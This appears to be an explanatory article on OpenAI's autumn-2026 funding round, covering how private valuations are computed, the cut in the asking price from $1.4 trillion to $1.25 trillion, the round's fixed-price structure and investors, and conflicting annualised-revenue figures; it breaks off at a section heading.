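# OpenAI's Asking Price in October 2026: From $1.4 Trillion to $1.25 Trillion

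## What does a $1.25 trillion valuation mean?

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, is not listed on a stock exchange. It raises money in funding rounds, in which it sells new shares privately to investment funds, other technology companies and, since March 2026, individuals who buy through their banks. In late September 2026 it began seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By 22 October it was negotiating at $1.25 trillion, and in November investors started paying in at that price. Most public information about the talks comes from reporters' unnamed sources and from investor documents the press obtained, and their reports sometimes conflict.

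The $1.25 trillion valuation is the price of one OpenAI share multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody has offered that amount for the whole company.

### From a share price to a headline figure

A private company's headline valuation is the price per share that its newest investors agreed to pay, multiplied by the number of shares. Unlike a listed company, it has no share price that changes by the second. The share count is "fully diluted", meaning it includes common shares (the ordinary kind, which founders and staff usually hold), preferred shares (which investors hold and can convert into common shares), and stock options, including those set aside for future staff but not yet granted.

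For OpenAI a contract that Amazon filed with the US securities regulator makes it possible to work the sum backwards. In Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter agreement of 27 February, the retailer promised to buy 50,895,254 OpenAI shares for $34,999,999,447.98, or about $687.69 each. OpenAI's headline valuation after that round was $852 billion. Divide the second number by the first and the company had roughly 1.24 billion shares, fully diluted. (Its charter permits far more. Donovan, in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, puts the total at about 23.4 billion, but that is a ceiling on what OpenAI may issue, and multiplying it by the share price would give a nonsensical $16 trillion.)

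A pre-money valuation is the value put on a company before a new investment; a post-money valuation adds the investment to that figure. On 31 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a round with $122 billion of committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The pre-money valuation was therefore $730 billion, the same figure that SoftBank Group, a Japanese investor in the round, gives in *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The new investors were buying about 14% of the company ($122 billion out of $852 billion), and the price they agreed set the headline value of the other 86%.

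The pre-money figure is more useful to follow during a negotiation, because the post-money figure changes with the amount raised even when the share price doesn't. OpenAI had announced $110 billion of commitments in February, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes record $122 billion round at $852 billion valuation* (2026). At $730 billion pre-money, that would have made $840 billion post-money. By the end of March, investors had added another $12 billion at the same share price, which raised the post-money figure to $852 billion.

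### How a round proceeds, and who paid in March

In most large rounds, one lead investor negotiates the price and terms, and the others usually accept them. The lead and the company first sign a term sheet, a short document that sets out the price and main conditions before lawyers draft the full contracts. In March's round, SoftBank shared the lead role with the venture capital firm a16z, D. E. Shaw Ventures, the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, the private equity firm TPG, and accounts advised by the fund manager T. Rowe Price.

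Most of the $122 billion came from three companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) put Amazon's share at $50 billion, and SoftBank's and the chipmaker Nvidia's at $30 billion each. The other $12 billion came from many investors, including Microsoft, Sequoia Capital, Thrive Capital, Temasek, Fidelity, affiliated funds of BlackRock, and individuals, who contributed just over $3 billion.

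Some of the committed money was conditional or due later. Amazon owed only $15 billion on 31 March. The other $35 billion falls due when OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares, and the obligation lapses if Amazon has not invested the money by the end of 2028, according to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). SoftBank split its $30 billion into three equal payments, for April, July and October. It made the July payment on schedule with borrowed money, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). So at least $55 billion of the $122 billion was money OpenAI could not count on having that spring, though the $852 billion valuation included all of it.

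Companies often take signatures in stages as well. At the first close, investors sign and pay for the first part of a round while the rest stays open. SoftBank had invested in OpenAI this way a year earlier. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* lists a first closing of $10 billion and a second of up to $30 billion, both at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion. Later investors in a staged round normally pay the same price as the first ones. A first close therefore shows that somebody has accepted the price, but it is little evidence of whether the company will fill the round.

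The autumn 2026 round was also a bridge round, which raises money to carry a company to a later event. The event here was an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times, cites sources who described the round as extra capital in place of an IPO that OpenAI had put off.

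### Comparing one round with the next

Someone who bought OpenAI shares in March can't accurately calculate the gain per share by comparing headline valuations if one includes newly raised money and the other does not.

Suppose the company has N shares once the old round is complete. The old post-money valuation is the old share price times N, because post-money counts the shares that the company has just sold. When the next round opens, the same N shares exist, and the new pre-money valuation is the new share price times N. Divide the second by the first and N cancels:

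new share price ÷ old share price = new pre-money valuation ÷ old post-money valuation

The $1.25 trillion is a pre-money figure, meaning that it excludes the new funds, according to CNBC's report of 22 October, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026). The right comparison is with March's post-money valuation of $852 billion, which gives a rise of about 47%. Comparing it with March's pre-money $730 billion would give 71%, but that counts the $122 billion that investors put in as a gain on their shares.

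The formula leaves out shares issued between the rounds. OpenAI pays staff partly in equity and has been buying start-ups, so the number of shares has probably grown somewhat. If it had grown by 5%, for example, the share price would have risen 40% instead of 47%.

Press reports freely mix pre-money and post-money valuations. In mid-September, Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that such a round would "roughly double OpenAI's most recent private valuation of $730bn". If the $1.5 trillion was pre-money, the increase over the $852 billion post-money figure would have been 76%.

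### Why the headline can overstate what a company is worth

The multiplication values every share at the price the newest investors paid. That is accurate for a listed company with one class of share, but usually not for a private company, because new investors tend to receive preferred shares with protections that older shares lack.

An investor who puts $100 million into a company at a post-money valuation of $1 billion owns 10% of it. Under the most common contract, when the company is sold she may either convert to common shares and take her 10%, or keep her preferred shares and get her $100 million back before the common shareholders receive anything. If the company sells for $2 billion, she converts and collects $200 million. If it sells for $500 million, 10% would be only $50 million, so she takes the $100 million. An employee's common shares have the same upside but lack this protection,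 yet the headline valuation prices every share as if it had it.

In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (2020), the finance professors William Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev examined 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They found that post-money valuations exceeded their estimates of fair value by 48% on average, and by more than 100% for 14 companies. Pricing common shares the same as the newest preferred shares overvalued the common shares by 56% on average. By their estimates, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

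Their method adapts stock option pricing. They first reconstructed each company's ownership structure from its certificate of incorporation, the legal filing that sets out what each class of share is entitled to. They then modelled the company's future value as a random path, with annual volatility of 90%, that ends at an uncertain date in an IPO, a sale or a liquidation. The contract terms determine what the newest investors would receive in each possible outcome. Finally, they assumed that those investors had paid a fair price for their shares and worked out what the whole company must be worth today for that price to be fair. The same calculation gives a value for each other class of share.

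The 2017 working-paper version of *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev) shows how much the gap between headline valuation and fair value depends on the terms of the deal. A company that raises $100 million at $1 billion post-money on plain terms has a fair value of $771 million, so the headline overstates its value by 30%. If the company promises the new investors twice their money back in a sale, the overstatement rises to 94%. If it guarantees that they at least break even in an IPO, the overstatement is 56%. The size of the round also affects the gap, which falls to 14% with $400 million of new money and rises to 44% with only $10 million.

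In October 2014, for example, the payments company Square sold shares at $15.46 each. With 388 million shares, its headline valuation was $6 billion. The buyers had first claim on any sale proceeds and a guarantee of at least $18.56 a share in an IPO. Gornall and Strebulaev's model gives a fair value of $2.2 billion. In November 2015 Square listed at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the IPO money, and the guarantee entitled the 2014 buyers to $93 million of extra shares.

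A company's reported valuation can rise while its fair value falls if it offers new investors generous enough terms. In the working paper's example, SpaceX's reported valuation rose 36% in August 2008, after several failed launches, because the company promised new investors double their money back. The model's estimate of its fair value fell 67%. For OpenAI's existing shareholders, a $1.4 trillion price with generous guarantees to new investors could be a worse deal than $1.25 trillion without them, so the price alone does not show how much investors were willing to give.

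The research has limits when applied to OpenAI. The 48% is an average over companies that were mostly worth a few billion dollars, and individual results in the working paper range from 5% to 250%. The model also assumes that the newest investors paid the right price for their shares. It measures differences in value between share classes, so it cannot detect whether the whole market is overpriced.

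### What is known about OpenAI's terms

Only part of the contract behind the March round is public. The investors bought Series C preferred stock, so the $852 billion headline valuation is based on the price of a preferred share. SoftBank disclosed that its shares convert automatically into common stock when OpenAI lists. Preferred shareholders ordinarily have the right to get their money back first, but that right ends on conversion, and OpenAI is planning for an IPO.

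Amazon's letter also has an anti-dilution clause. If OpenAI issues dilutive new shares that entitle other Series C holders to a better conversion rate, Amazon gets the same improvement on the shares it has yet to buy. The letter leaves the details to the Series C Certificate of Designation, which Amazon did not attach to its filing. Several other provisions, including the milestones, are blacked out. The letter does not specify how much Series C holders would recover in a sale, whether they rank ahead of earlier investors, or whether they have any guarantee in a low-priced IPO. Square's guarantee gave investors extra shares on conversion, so automatic conversion would not rule out such a guarantee.

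I think these fragments fit the plain case better than the Square case, but two disclosed terms are weak evidence, and OpenAI has not published the contract for the autumn round.

### What fell in October

The $1.4 trillion was an asking price, a valuation that a company proposes to investors before anyone has paid it. *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had not signed a term sheet with any investor, and Bloomberg's sources warned that the terms could change. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) then reported that the figure had fallen to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American investment firm Coatue now leading the round. OpenAI had therefore lowered its asking price by $150 billion, or about 11%.

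A valuation actually falls when a company sells new shares for less than earlier buyers paid, which investors call a down round. A down round can trigger anti-dilution clauses like the one in Amazon's letter and force shareholders to record losses. SoftBank, for example, revalues its OpenAI stake every quarter and reports the change in its profits. The October cut gave no cause to invoke such clauses or record losses, because $1.25 trillion was still well above the March price, the last that anyone had paid.

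Investors had paid the lower price for some shares by early November, when OpenAI had raised $11 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The round was still open on 2 December, when *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had extended it. The $1.25 trillion valuation was still an asking price for the shares OpenAI had not yet sold.

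## Where did the $1.4 trillion price come from?

In September 2026, large investors approached OpenAI with a proposal to buy shares at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, and by the end of the month it was seeking about $1.4 trillion. Neither side has published a calculation behind its number. The talks became public within days of an announcement that OpenAI would not list its shares that year.

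### The postponed IPO

OpenAI announced on Monday 8 June that it had filed confidential IPO paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. A confidential filing lets the regulator review a draft prospectus before the public can read it, and does not commit the company to a date. OpenAI announced the filing only because it expected the news to leak, according to Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026).

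Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told an all-hands meeting on 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). CNBC got the remarks from two people familiar with them. An earlier date depended on the business continuing to grow fast, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Friar also played down the public offering, calling it "another fundraise", and said the $122 billion round in March gave OpenAI flexibility over timing.

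Three weeks later, Sam Altman, the chief executive, ruled out an IPO in 2026. He did so on Friday 11 September, in an interview with the editor-in-chief of Fortune, though many accounts date the remark to 12 September, when the magazine published it. Asked to choose between 2026 and 2027, he answered "I would say not 2026", as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that this was the first time anyone at OpenAI had confirmed on the record that there would be no IPO in 2026.

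Altman said OpenAI first had a lot to do on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), and on how companies and governments could work together. He gave a more practical reason on 29 September, when he told Bloomberg TV that OpenAI was adjusting to a "new level" of AI capability and wanted to make some decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that failed its internal safety tests. When a listed company cancels a flagship product, its share price reacts the same day, and the company has to explain the lost sales to shareholders at the end of the quarter.

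The public mood had also changed. In the week of the Fortune interview, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and its main rival Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic over safety. Estrada recounts that calls to slow AI development followed Coxon's post about his resignation.

Safety was probably only part of the explanation. According to Dina, OpenAI had signalled before August that it might wait until 2027 to get a higher price. It had other commercial reasons to wait that summer. Anthropic had just overtaken it on quarterly revenue, OpenAI's losses had widened sharply, and shares in the recently listed SpaceX were trading unevenly. Friar had also named 2027 as the likely year before Altman ruled out the last few months of 2026.

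### Three valuations in two weeks

Press reports in the second half of September put three different valuations on OpenAI.

| Date of report | Valuation | Whose figure | Outlets | New money included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | About $1.2 trillion | Investors who approached OpenAI | Financial Times, Bloomberg | Not specified |
| 16 September | At least $1.5 trillion | OpenAI's view of its own worth | New York Times | Not specified |
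| 29 September | About $1.4 trillion | OpenAI's target for the round | Bloomberg, The Information | No |

The Financial Times was first to report the talks, and said that investors had started them. Its sources described the talks as early and expected that the figure might change over the coming months. The same week, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* put the possible valuation at "$1.2 trillion or more", so $1.2 trillion may have been the bottom of a range. Hilotin's *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* describes a Reuters story as independent reporting, but Reuters attributed the news to the Financial Times.

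It isn't obvious why OpenAI would want more money so soon. Friar had told staff a month earlier that the March round gave the company room to choose its moment. Bloomberg's sources, as Dina relayed on 16 September, said new capital could let OpenAI delay its listing by one or two quarters and pay for more acquisitions. OpenAI had already spent billions of dollars on start-ups, including designer Jony Ive's device company. And at least $55 billion of the March money was conditional or due later.

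The claim that investors made the first move deserves some caution. One of Bloomberg's sources repeated it on 29 September, saying that investors were leading the demand for the round. The source was anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether they were close to OpenAI, and a company raising money benefits if buyers believe that others already want to invest. But the Financial Times and the New York Times both described an approach by investors, and an IPO delay is a plausible reason for one, because funds that had planned to buy at the listing now faced a wait of months.

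OpenAI's estimate was at least a quarter higher than the investors' figure. According to the New York Times, the company based its case on growing demand for Codex, its coding tool, and on its latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newspaper's sources stressed that OpenAI had made no decisions.

Friar had made a similar argument in public a week before, at a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September. She said OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) had risen 20% from June to July, and its revenue from business customers had risen 32%. Hilotin links the 20% rise to the release of GPT-5.6 and puts annualised revenue at more than $40 billion.

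When revenue grows that fast, a buyer and a seller can easily disagree about price even if they agree on the method. Both sides might value OpenAI at the same multiple of its annualised revenue, but the investors might use the latest figure they have seen while OpenAI uses its forecast for a few weeks later. At 20% a month, revenue grows by 25% in about five weeks, which is enough to raise the valuation from $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. But growth in the month after a major product release is a poor guide to growth in the following months, so investors had good reason not to pay for growth that had yet to happen.

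### Was the $1.2 trillion pre-money?

The reports do not settle this. Dina and The Information give the figure without saying whether it includes the new investment. Bloomberg's story of 29 September, carried by The Straits Times, said the $1.4 trillion excluded the money raised, but mentioned the earlier $1.2 trillion without that qualification.

There are only weak, conflicting hints in other accounts about whether the figures are pre-money or post-money. Hilotin wrote that the financing "could value the company at about $1.2 trillion", which suggests a post-money figure, but journalists use the same phrase for pre-money valuations. Dina compared the $1.5 trillion with March's pre-money figure of $730 billion, which would make sense if the September figures were also pre-money, but he may have chosen the more convenient of the two March numbers.

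Whether the $1.2 trillion was pre-money or post-money matters little for a round of this size. If it was pre-money, the investors were proposing to pay about 41% more per share than the March buyers had, ignoring any shares issued in between. If it was post-money and the round was $30 billion, the pre-money valuation was $1.17 trillion and the increase was about 37%. The $30 billion difference is 2.5% of the total and may well be smaller than the rounding in "about $1.2 trillion". The distinction would matter more for a much larger round. With $100 billion of new money, a post-money valuation of $1.2 trillion would mean a pre-money valuation of $1.1 trillion and an increase of 29%.

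### The target of 29 September

OpenAI's target of about $1.4 trillion was two-thirds of the way from the investors' figure to its own. No lead investor had accepted the target, though it looks like a compromise in OpenAI's favour.

Two comparisons may have made $1.4 trillion attractive. It was about 20 times OpenAI's annualised revenue, which the press was then reporting as nearly $70 billion, a figure later disputed. Bloomberg also noted that it could put OpenAI back above the latest private valuation of Anthropic, its competitor for business customers, ahead of both companies' planned IPOs. Nobody has reported that OpenAI chose its target for either reason.

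Bloomberg and The Information both published the $1.4 trillion target on Tuesday 29 September. *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round* (Rao, 2026) credited Bloomberg with the news the next morning, and in November EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026) also dated Bloomberg's account to 29 September. The offer is sometimes dated to early October, but the price was already public by then. The October date may be right for the formal pitch, because the talks were at an early stage and OpenAI may not have made that pitch to many investors until the first days of the month.

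### Did OpenAI ask for $1.5 trillion?

The size of the original request was disputed after investors had paid the lower price. On 7 November, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) said that press reports had put the first request at $1.4 trillion, while two investors put it at $1.5 trillion. Friar had rejected this account in a television interview on 6 November. In Ehsan's paraphrase, she said that the higher figure came from a media report, not from OpenAI.

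Friar's "higher figure" could be either $1.4 trillion or $1.5 trillion. The second is the more natural reading, because Ehsan reports her remark directly after the two investors' $1.5 trillion. But she was confirming a price of $1.25 trillion, and $1.4 trillion is also higher than that.

If she meant $1.5 trillion, her denial is easy to reconcile with the September coverage. The New York Times presented that number as what OpenAI thought it was worth, and a company can think that without offering shares at that price. The two investors may have heard the figure in early conversations and remembered it as the asking price, or read it in the newspaper.

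A denial of the $1.4 trillion figure would be harder to accept. Bloomberg and The Information reported it on the same day, and Bloomberg cited several people who said the company was seeking that valuation. OpenAI could have corrected the number at the time but declined to comment, and more than five weeks passed before Friar's interview. Her statement could still be true in a narrow sense if an investor or adviser first suggested the figure and OpenAI adopted it, but OpenAI would still have sought $1.4 trillion.

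Both sides also had a reason to favor their own version. Friar spoke while the round was still open, with up to $9 billion more to come, and buyers are likely to hold out for a better deal if they think a seller has just cut its price. For investors who bought in at $1.25 trillion, a higher starting price makes their deal look better.

Later repetition of the $1.5 trillion figure adds little support. Talk Fuse's *OpenAI secures $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), an aggregator's summary, states as fact that OpenAI "had initially sought" that valuation and doesn't mention the two investors. Its other details closely match Ehsan's, including the names of two participants in the round and the estimates of Anthropic's value, so both are probably based on the same original story.

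The best-supported account is that OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion and asked for $1.4 trillion. If the two investors remembered correctly, the later reduction was $250 billion, or 17%, instead of $150 billion. The reduced price of $1.25 trillion was still about 4% higher than the $1.2 trillion the investors had first proposed, assuming that their figure was also pre-money.

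## Why did OpenAI offer the round at a fixed price with no lead investor?

By 5 October 2026 OpenAI was offering the round to potential investors at a fixed valuation of $1.4 trillion. In most large rounds a lead investor negotiates the price, but this one had none. OpenAI declined to comment, so outsiders can only infer its reasons. Most likely, it wanted to avoid a lead investor bargaining from about $1.2 trillion, where investors had opened the talks.

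The claim that OpenAI offered the round at a fixed price comes only from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Stanciuc (2026) relayed it in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* on the evening of 5 October, and 凤凰网's *报道：OpenAI正与阿联酋基金、贝莱德洽谈300亿美元融资轮* (2026) did so the next morning. The Chinese article gives the March figures at a tenth of their true size and wrongly calls the new round OpenAI's largest, but it agrees with Stanciuc on the pricing. An early version of Bloomberg's text, carried in The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026), does not mention a fixed price. "Fixed" describes only how OpenAI made the offer, since 17 days later it was negotiating at $1.25 trillion.

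### Two ways to price a round

In an ordinary round, investors propose the price. The company shows summary accounts to several funds, and those interested reply with term sheets that each name a valuation, an amount and conditions. The company bargains with the best bidders, picks one as lead and signs its term sheet. Before the lead pays, its accountants check that the revenue is real and correctly recorded, and its lawyers read the main contracts and count the shares. If they find a problem, the lead can ask for a lower price or withdraw.

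The other investors then usually join on the lead's terms. They do some checking of their own, but a fund investing $50 million can't spend as much on it as one investing $3 billion. They rely partly on the lead's judgment, because the lead has seen the accounts and will lose a lot if it agrees to too high a price. When the investment firm Dragoneer led an OpenAI fundraising in August 2025, for example, it invested $2.8 billion, and OpenAI came to represent about 10% of the firm's funds, according to Fortune (2025).

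In a fixed-price round, the company sets the valuation and each investor decides only whether to buy and how much. Every fund has to judge the accounts for itself. Since none has to commit first, an unsure fund does best to wait and see who else buys, but the round fails if they all wait. Sellers often deal with this by finding an anchor investor, who promises a large sum early without necessarily negotiating the price. Bloomberg's sources said the funds from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would "help anchor" the round. OpenAI seems to have wanted the reassurance of a big early buyer without letting that buyer set the valuation.

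A seller also learns less from a fixed price. Suppose five funds privately value a company at $1.1 trillion, $1.2 trillion, $1.25 trillion, $1.3 trillion and $1.45 trillion. If they submit term sheets, the company sees five valuations, even if each fund bids a little below its true estimate. If the company offers shares at $1.4 trillion, it gets one acceptance and four refusals, and can't tell whether the four would have paid $1.35 trillion or $1.1 trillion. The one buyer also has reason to worry, because it is the most optimistic of the five and may be wrong. At $1.25 trillion, three of the funds would buy.

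### How OpenAI priced its earlier rounds

OpenAI's previous large rounds all had a lead, at least in name.

| Round | New money | Valuation including new money | Reported lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | About $6.5 billion | About $157 billion | Thrive Capital |
| 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| August 2025 | $8.3 billion | $300 billion | Dragoneer |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | SoftBank, with five co-leads |
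| Autumn 2026, as offered | At least $30 billion | About $1.43 trillion | None by 5 October |

In September 2024, PYMNTS relayed reports that OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion at a $150 billion valuation, with the venture capital firm Thrive Capital leading. MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi Investors In Talks For OpenAI’s Potential $50 Billion Funding Round* gives the final valuation as about $157 billion. The difference is close to the amount of new money, so OpenAI appears to have got its asking price. The next year, Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI seeks $40 billion with backing from UAE, Saudi, and Indian investors* reported that SoftBank was leading the $40 billion round. SoftBank's contract allowed it to supply the whole sum.

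By contrast, Dragoneer bought at the $300 billion valuation that SoftBank had already accepted, so it probably didn't negotiate the headline price. SoftBank's five co-leads in March 2026, including MGX and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), probably didn't either. They led a final portion of about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026). Amazon's letter agreement had set out the share price almost a month earlier.

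OpenAI had therefore successfully sold billions of dollars of shares at a preset price twice in just over a year. In August 2025 demand was five times the amount on offer, or roughly $41 billion of shares. OpenAI gave priority to new investors, which annoyed some early backers who received less than they wanted. But both times a very large investor had already agreed to the price. In October 2026 nobody had agreed to $1.4 trillion, and the only investors whose figure the press had reported had proposed about $200 billion less.

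### What OpenAI stood to gain and lose

A fixed price can save time, because the company offers everyone the same terms and can talk to many funds at once. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026) appeared on 21 January, but Amazon did not sign until 27 February, and the round closed on 31 March, almost ten weeks after the story. OpenAI may also have had a reason to hurry in the autumn. Dina noted that its rival Anthropic could list as soon as that season, and a large share sale by Anthropic would compete for some of the same investors' money.

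The method also let OpenAI start high. A lead investor would have had the $1.2 trillion proposal as a reference point, and might have asked for guarantees or other special terms in return for going first. Because OpenAI set the price itself, investors had to argue down from $1.4 trillion. If demand was as strong as Bloomberg's source had suggested in September, OpenAI could fill the round without letting any one investor negotiate on behalf of the others.

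The higher price would have made little difference to dilution, the fall in existing owners' percentage of a company when it issues new shares. Raising $30 billion means selling 2.1% of the company at $1.4 trillion before new money, or 2.3% at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI could have accepted the lower price from a lead investor at the start and given up only about a quarter of a percentage point more. It probably cared more about how the price would affect the other 98% of the company. The price of a round affects what employees think their shares are worth, how many shares the company must give when it buys a start-up with stock, and what investors expect to pay at the IPO.

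The drawback was that OpenAI was asking investors to trust a price that no outsider had tested. A lead investor could have told the other funds that its accountants had examined OpenAI's books, which mattered more than usual because the company's reported revenue was open to dispute.

A price cut was also likely to be embarrassing, because OpenAI had quoted one figure to several institutions at once. When a lead investor bargains a company down, the two sides usually do it in private and the public learns only the final price. By 2 December, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) had relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had lowered both the amount and the valuation because of limited investor interest. The fixed offer only partly caused this publicity, since the $1.4 trillion target had leaked on 29 September, before anyone reported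 that it was fixed.

A price range would have made a price cut harder to spot. In January Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $750 billion to $830 billion. It raised money at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after. That was just below the range or just above it, depending on which measure the sources meant, so an outsider could not have been confident that OpenAI had cut its price.

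### Whom OpenAI approached

All five institutions named in the first reports, or funds connected to them, appear in OpenAI's list of investors in the March round. BlackRock took part through affiliated funds, and the University of California through UC Investments, which manages its money.

This may help explain why OpenAI thought it could do without a lead. These investors had examined the company about six months earlier and did not need an introduction. But their agreement would have been weaker evidence for newcomers, because existing shareholders benefit from a high headline price. If a fund bought $1 billion of shares in March and now buys another $100 million at a $1.4 trillion valuation, its March shares rise by about $640 million on paper. If the company is worth only $1.25 trillion, the fund has overpaid by about $11 million on the new shares. The paper gain will not last if the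 IPO price is lower, but until then the fund can report it to its own backers.

MGX was the most important of the five. The Abu Dhabi state-owned investor Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched it in March 2024 to invest in AI, including data centres and chips. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president. MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, at the $157 billion valuation. A year later it bought more shares at a $500 billion valuation in a $6.6 billion secondary sale, where the money went to existing shareholders rather than to OpenAI. It then co-led the last part of the March round.

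MGX had plenty to spend, having raised close to $50 billion in 2026, according to Stanciuc. eWEEK's *OpenAI Pursues $50B Investment From Middle East* reports that the seven biggest Gulf wealth funds invested $126 billion in 2025, or 43% of what all sovereign funds invested worldwide. MGX and other UAE funds discussed forming a syndicate to invest up to $10 billion together. An investment of $10 billion would have been a third of the round, about the same share that Dragoneer took in August 2025.

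MGX also owns stakes in Anthropic and in xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded. It knows what shares in OpenAI's competitors cost and is therefore a good judge of OpenAI's price, so its agreement to $1.4 trillion would have made that price more credible. But MGX did not need OpenAI to invest in AI, so it could easily refuse.

The fund also had interests beyond the share price. G42, one of its founders, is working with OpenAI on a 5-gigawatt cluster of data centres, and OpenAI chose the UAE as the first foreign site for Stargate, its data-centre programme. A UAE fund might accept a high price partly to protect that relationship. Other investors would then learn less from its purchase than from one by a fund seeking only a financial return.

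BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, was discussing an investment alongside the UAE syndicate. It manages money for pension funds and ordinary savers and is a major buyer of listed shares, so its presence might have reassured investors ahead of an IPO. BlackRock and MGX already run a $30 billion infrastructure vehicle with Microsoft and Nvidia, and Stanciuc concludes that the pairing was "not a coincidence". She may be right, but Bloomberg's sources did not say who brought BlackRock into the talks, and both firms already owned stakes in OpenAI.

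The University of California's endowment had discussed taking part. Endowments invest for the long term and can usually tolerate a delayed IPO better than a fund that must soon return money to its backers. Thrive, a lead investor in 2024, and Andreessen Horowitz, a lead investor in March, were discussing further investments. Because they already knew the company well, their participation would have done little to show that new investors accepted the price.

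None of these discussions was a commitment. Several people told Bloomberg about the talks with the UAE funds and BlackRock, but only one gave the $10 billion figure, which was a maximum for the whole group. The reports gave no amounts for BlackRock, the endowment, Thrive or Andreessen Horowitz. BlackRock and Thrive declined to comment, and MGX, the university and Andreessen Horowitz did not respond. At the end of October, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, relayed a Financial Times report that some investors had reduced their commitments.

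Even if the UAE funds had paid the full $10 billion, OpenAI would still have needed at least $20 billion from other investors at a price no lead had endorsed. UAE investors and Coatue eventually agreed to lead the round, but only at $1.25 trillion.

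## Was OpenAI's annualised revenue $70 billion or $50 billion?

In late September 2026, the press put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion. On 8 October, three days after news of the fixed-price offer, the Financial Times reported that it was close to $50 billion. Both figures are for September. The higher one includes money that customers paid to OpenAI's partners, such as cloud companies that sell access to its models, while the lower one leaves out most or all of the partners' share. The $50 billion figure is the better guide to OpenAI's own revenue because it fits the company's quarterly results. Nobody has published enough detail to explain the full $20 billion difference.

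### What annualised revenue measures

Companies usually annualise revenue by multiplying one month's figure by 12. At $50 billion, OpenAI was taking in about $4.2 billion a month.

OpenAI has never had revenue of $50 billion in a year. The research firm Sacra puts its revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue was nearly 50% higher than in the second, which would be about $10 billion. That brings the nine-month total to roughly $22 billion. If OpenAI kept up the $50 billion pace from October to December, it would finish the year with about $35 billion.

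Start-ups like annualised revenue because last year's sales are out of date for a company that grows 50% in a quarter. But the month used may be unusual, and multiplying its revenue by 12 magnifies the distortion. The measure also ignores costs. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives an operating loss of $13.5 billion for OpenAI's latest quarter, more than its revenue for the quarter.

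According to Landymore, OpenAI calculates its annualised revenue by combining the revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year, based on recent usage. Subscriptions are fairly predictable, but usage can drop quickly if a business finishes a project or switches to a competitor's model.

ChatGPT's advertising shows how much a short burst of sales can raise annualised revenue. Friar, the finance chief, said in early December that advertising was running at $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). If OpenAI annualises monthly sales, an extra $83 million in one month adds about $1 billion. Advertisers spend heavily in late November and may well cut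 back in January.

### Where the two figures came from

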